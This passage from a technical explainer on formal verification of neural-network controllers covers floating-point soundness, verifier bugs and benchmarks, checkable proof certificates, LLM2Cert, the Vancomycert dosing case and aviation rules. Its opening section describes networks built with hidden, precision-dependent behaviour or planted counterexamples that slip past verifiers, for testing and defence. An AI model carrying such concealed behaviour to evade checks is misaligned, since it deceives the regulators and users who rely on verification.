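CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original images from one dataset but none of the dimmed ones. This looseness acted as a safety margin, but Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN fail by designing a network for that purpose.

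Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that even when a verifier correctly bounds a network's exact output, the deployed network can produce outputs outside those bounds. They then tested ten verifier set-ups on four kinds of network with hidden behaviour that depends on the computing environment, and all ten missed it in two of the kinds. In one, the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. In the other, the hidden behaviour is possible in principle but did not appear in any of the eight environments they tried. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such networks, but a regulator cannot assume that a vendor trained its network in the ordinary way.

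Rounding is often easier to handle in control than in image classification. The robust invariant described earlier, with |x| at most 1 and |y| at most 0.75, tolerates an error of 0.25 in each variable, which is far more than rounding normally causes in a small network. Engineers still have to prove a bound on the rounding error for their particular network, because the error can be arbitrarily large, as Szász and colleagues show.

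Policies that choose from a list of actions are more sensitive to small errors. If "climb" and "descend" have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the policy chooses. The proof can allow for this by requiring both actions to be safe wherever their scores differ by less than the possible error.

Another option is to make the deployed arithmetic match the proof. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound if the deployed network always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that rounding can eliminate the numerical error.

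It is also possible to verify the network's program code, including its rounding, but this is hard. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without added models of mathematical functions, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. PeSCo passed ten programs that violate their property, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

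### Bugs in verifiers

A wrong "safe" verdict is hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses networks trained to have known counterexamples. Each network misclassifies chosen inputs that are hard to find with the usual searches for errors. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 problems with planted counterexamples, and a "verified" result on any of these problems is wrong.

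α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave up to ten false proofs, depending on their settings. Both rely on a library that assumed the windows in a network's averaging layers never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, and the cause is still unknown. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have been weak evidence here, because they shared the faulty code.

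None of the tools gave a false proof for fully connected ReLU networks, the type most verified controllers use, but they also missed most of the counterexamples planted in these networks. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists Marabou as sound and complete, which is true of the algorithm but was not true of every release.

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, relies mostly on other tools' results to reveal a tool's mistakes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A guess therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A wrong "safe" answer receives no penalty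 if no other tool finds a counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues recount that in the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems with an external solver. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark, based on SoundnessBench, in which every problem has a counterexample, so any "safe" answer probably indicates a bug.

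In the 2026 round, the organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so "safe" and "unsafe" could both count as correct answers to the same problem. A counterexample's input must now satisfy its limits exactly. If its output misses the output limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still earns its points, but tools that answered "safe" don't lose any. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in the closest cases still depends on which software runs the network.

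### Proofs that a small program can check

If a verifier records its reasoning, a much smaller program can check that reasoning. The verifier can then use approximate arithmetic, or even contain bugs, because the checker rejects any proof with a wrong step. Using an inductive invariant already separates finding the invariant from checking it. But when the controller is a neural network, checking the inductive condition is a large computation, so the result of this check needs a certificate too.

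In the two-variable system, part of the check is to show that y′ is never below −1 on the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1. A verifier can assume that y′ is below −1 and derive a contradiction in each of two cases:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the network gives y′ = −0.5x. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by −0.5 gives y′ ≥ −0.5, a contradiction.
- If x is between −1 and 0, y′ is again −0.5x. Multiplying x ≤ 0 by −0.5 gives y′ ≥ 0, also a contradiction.

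The certificate consists of the two cases and the multiplier for each. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole square and repeats the arithmetic with exact fractions. Such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution (Farkas' lemma), so the method works for any ReLU network once the state of every ReLU is fixed.

Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz (2022) added proofs of this kind to Marabou. Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker for these proofs in the theorem prover Imandra and proved the checker correct. The main drawback is the size of the proof, which has to include every case the verifier considered. Zhou and colleagues also note that this method is specific to one verifier, so it cannot check the results of most others.

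### Certificates proposed by a language model

LLM2Cert uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the untrusted search. Given a system's equations, the model proposes a formula for a certificate and, if necessary, for a controller. The program lists the conditions the certificate must satisfy and rejects the certificate if any condition fails at a sampled state. SMT solvers then try to prove most of the conditions, with a limit of 30 seconds each.

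If the solvers can't settle a condition, the model writes a proof in Lean, a proof assistant with a small kernel that checks every step. The model may not change the statement it has to prove, and the program rejects proofs that contain gaps or extra axioms.

In one example, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and, as the invariant, the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The solvers proved that the controller respects its limits and that the invariant contains the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones. The remaining condition, that the state moves inwards at the edge of the invariant, involves a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The model proved this condition in Lean on its third attempt, by showing that 1 − x² − y² increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the edge.

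LLM2Cert found verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems. SMT solvers proved 253 of the 296 conditions in these certificates and Lean proved the other 43, so most of the results still depend on the solvers being correct. When Cao and colleagues used only Lean on all 81 certificates, it verified 64, taking about 10 minutes each on average, while the solvers took seconds where they succeeded. The controllers are short formulas, so the results do not show that Lean could handle a neural network.

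### Vancomycert

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verified a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. It sets a dose every 12 hours based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

As in the earlier drug example, the current concentration plus the new dose's own peak must stay within the limit. Vehicle, a specification language, translates this rule into queries for Marabou and a statement for the proof assistant Rocq.

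| Statement | Tool | Status |
|---|---|---|
| If every dose follows the rule, the concentration from these doses never exceeds the limit | Rocq | proved for any number of doses |
| The network follows the rule for all patients in the chosen ranges | Marabou | checked, then added to Rocq as an axiom |
| The patient's drug constants are valid | Vehicle | checked for each patient |
| The approximations of the exponential terms are correct | Rocq | left for Rocq to verify |
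| The patient's body follows the drug model | none | assumed |

The connection between the tools is weakest at the axiom, which Rocq accepts without a certificate from Marabou. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore invalidate the proof, as Sirman and colleagues acknowledge.

When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, Marabou also checks only that the dose is below a small number ε, but the proof treats such a dose as zero. The exported network always outputs a positive dose, so the delivery system has to give nothing when the output is below ε.

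The theorem also has a gap at the start of treatment. Its total includes only the drug from the controller's own doses and omits any drug already in the blood, even though that drug affects the size of the first dose. The same argument could cover this drug if its concentration is already falling, but the published theorem does not.

Another problem is that Marabou checked only white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. A healthy count is often below 7,500, so a patient who recovers may fall below this range. Sirman and colleagues argue that changes in temperature and cell count do not matter because the rule concerns only the drug concentration. But the network uses all five inputs to choose the dose, so Marabou's result does not cover a patient whose count is below the range.

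The drug model is also unrealistic for vancomycin. It describes a medicine that patients swallow and absorb gradually, but the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so hospitals give it intravenously for severe infections. Sirman and colleagues presented the system as a demonstration of the method and did not evaluate how well the network treats patients.

### What aviation authorities require

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, allows formal proofs to replace some tests. Developers must show that the proof method is sound and justify every assumption. They must still test the software on the target computer.

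Under DO-178C, a verification tool needs its own approval, called qualification, if developers rely on its output without checking it. This is a practical reason to use checkable proofs, since a small checker should be easier to qualify than a complete verifier.

Proofs are only part of what regulators want for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that also calls for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the range of operating conditions. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later edition. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap, which sets no certification requirements, proposes a gradual approach and distinguishes systems that stop learning before deployment from those that continue. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write ARP6983, a development standard for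 machine learning in aviation.

### What remains to be trusted

Even if a verified checker accepts a certificate for every proof, people still have to trust the checker's logic and the computer that runs it. The risk is small because several independent checkers can examine the same proof.

A more likely mistake is that users misunderstand what the theorem means. For example, the safety theorem in LLM2Cert covers a run only while it stays within a chosen region. If a run can leave that region, become unsafe and return, the theorem is still true but the system is not safe. Someone who understands the plant therefore has to read the theorem's statement and definitions, but not its proof.

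The deployed controller must also be the one that the proof describes. In Vancomycert, the software subtracts an average from each patient measurement and divides by a standard deviation before passing the result to the network. These averages and standard deviations are stored in files. If the hospital's software loads different values, the same network can choose different doses and the proof no longer applies. Engineers can prevent this by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, these files and the compiled program, and checking it before each start.
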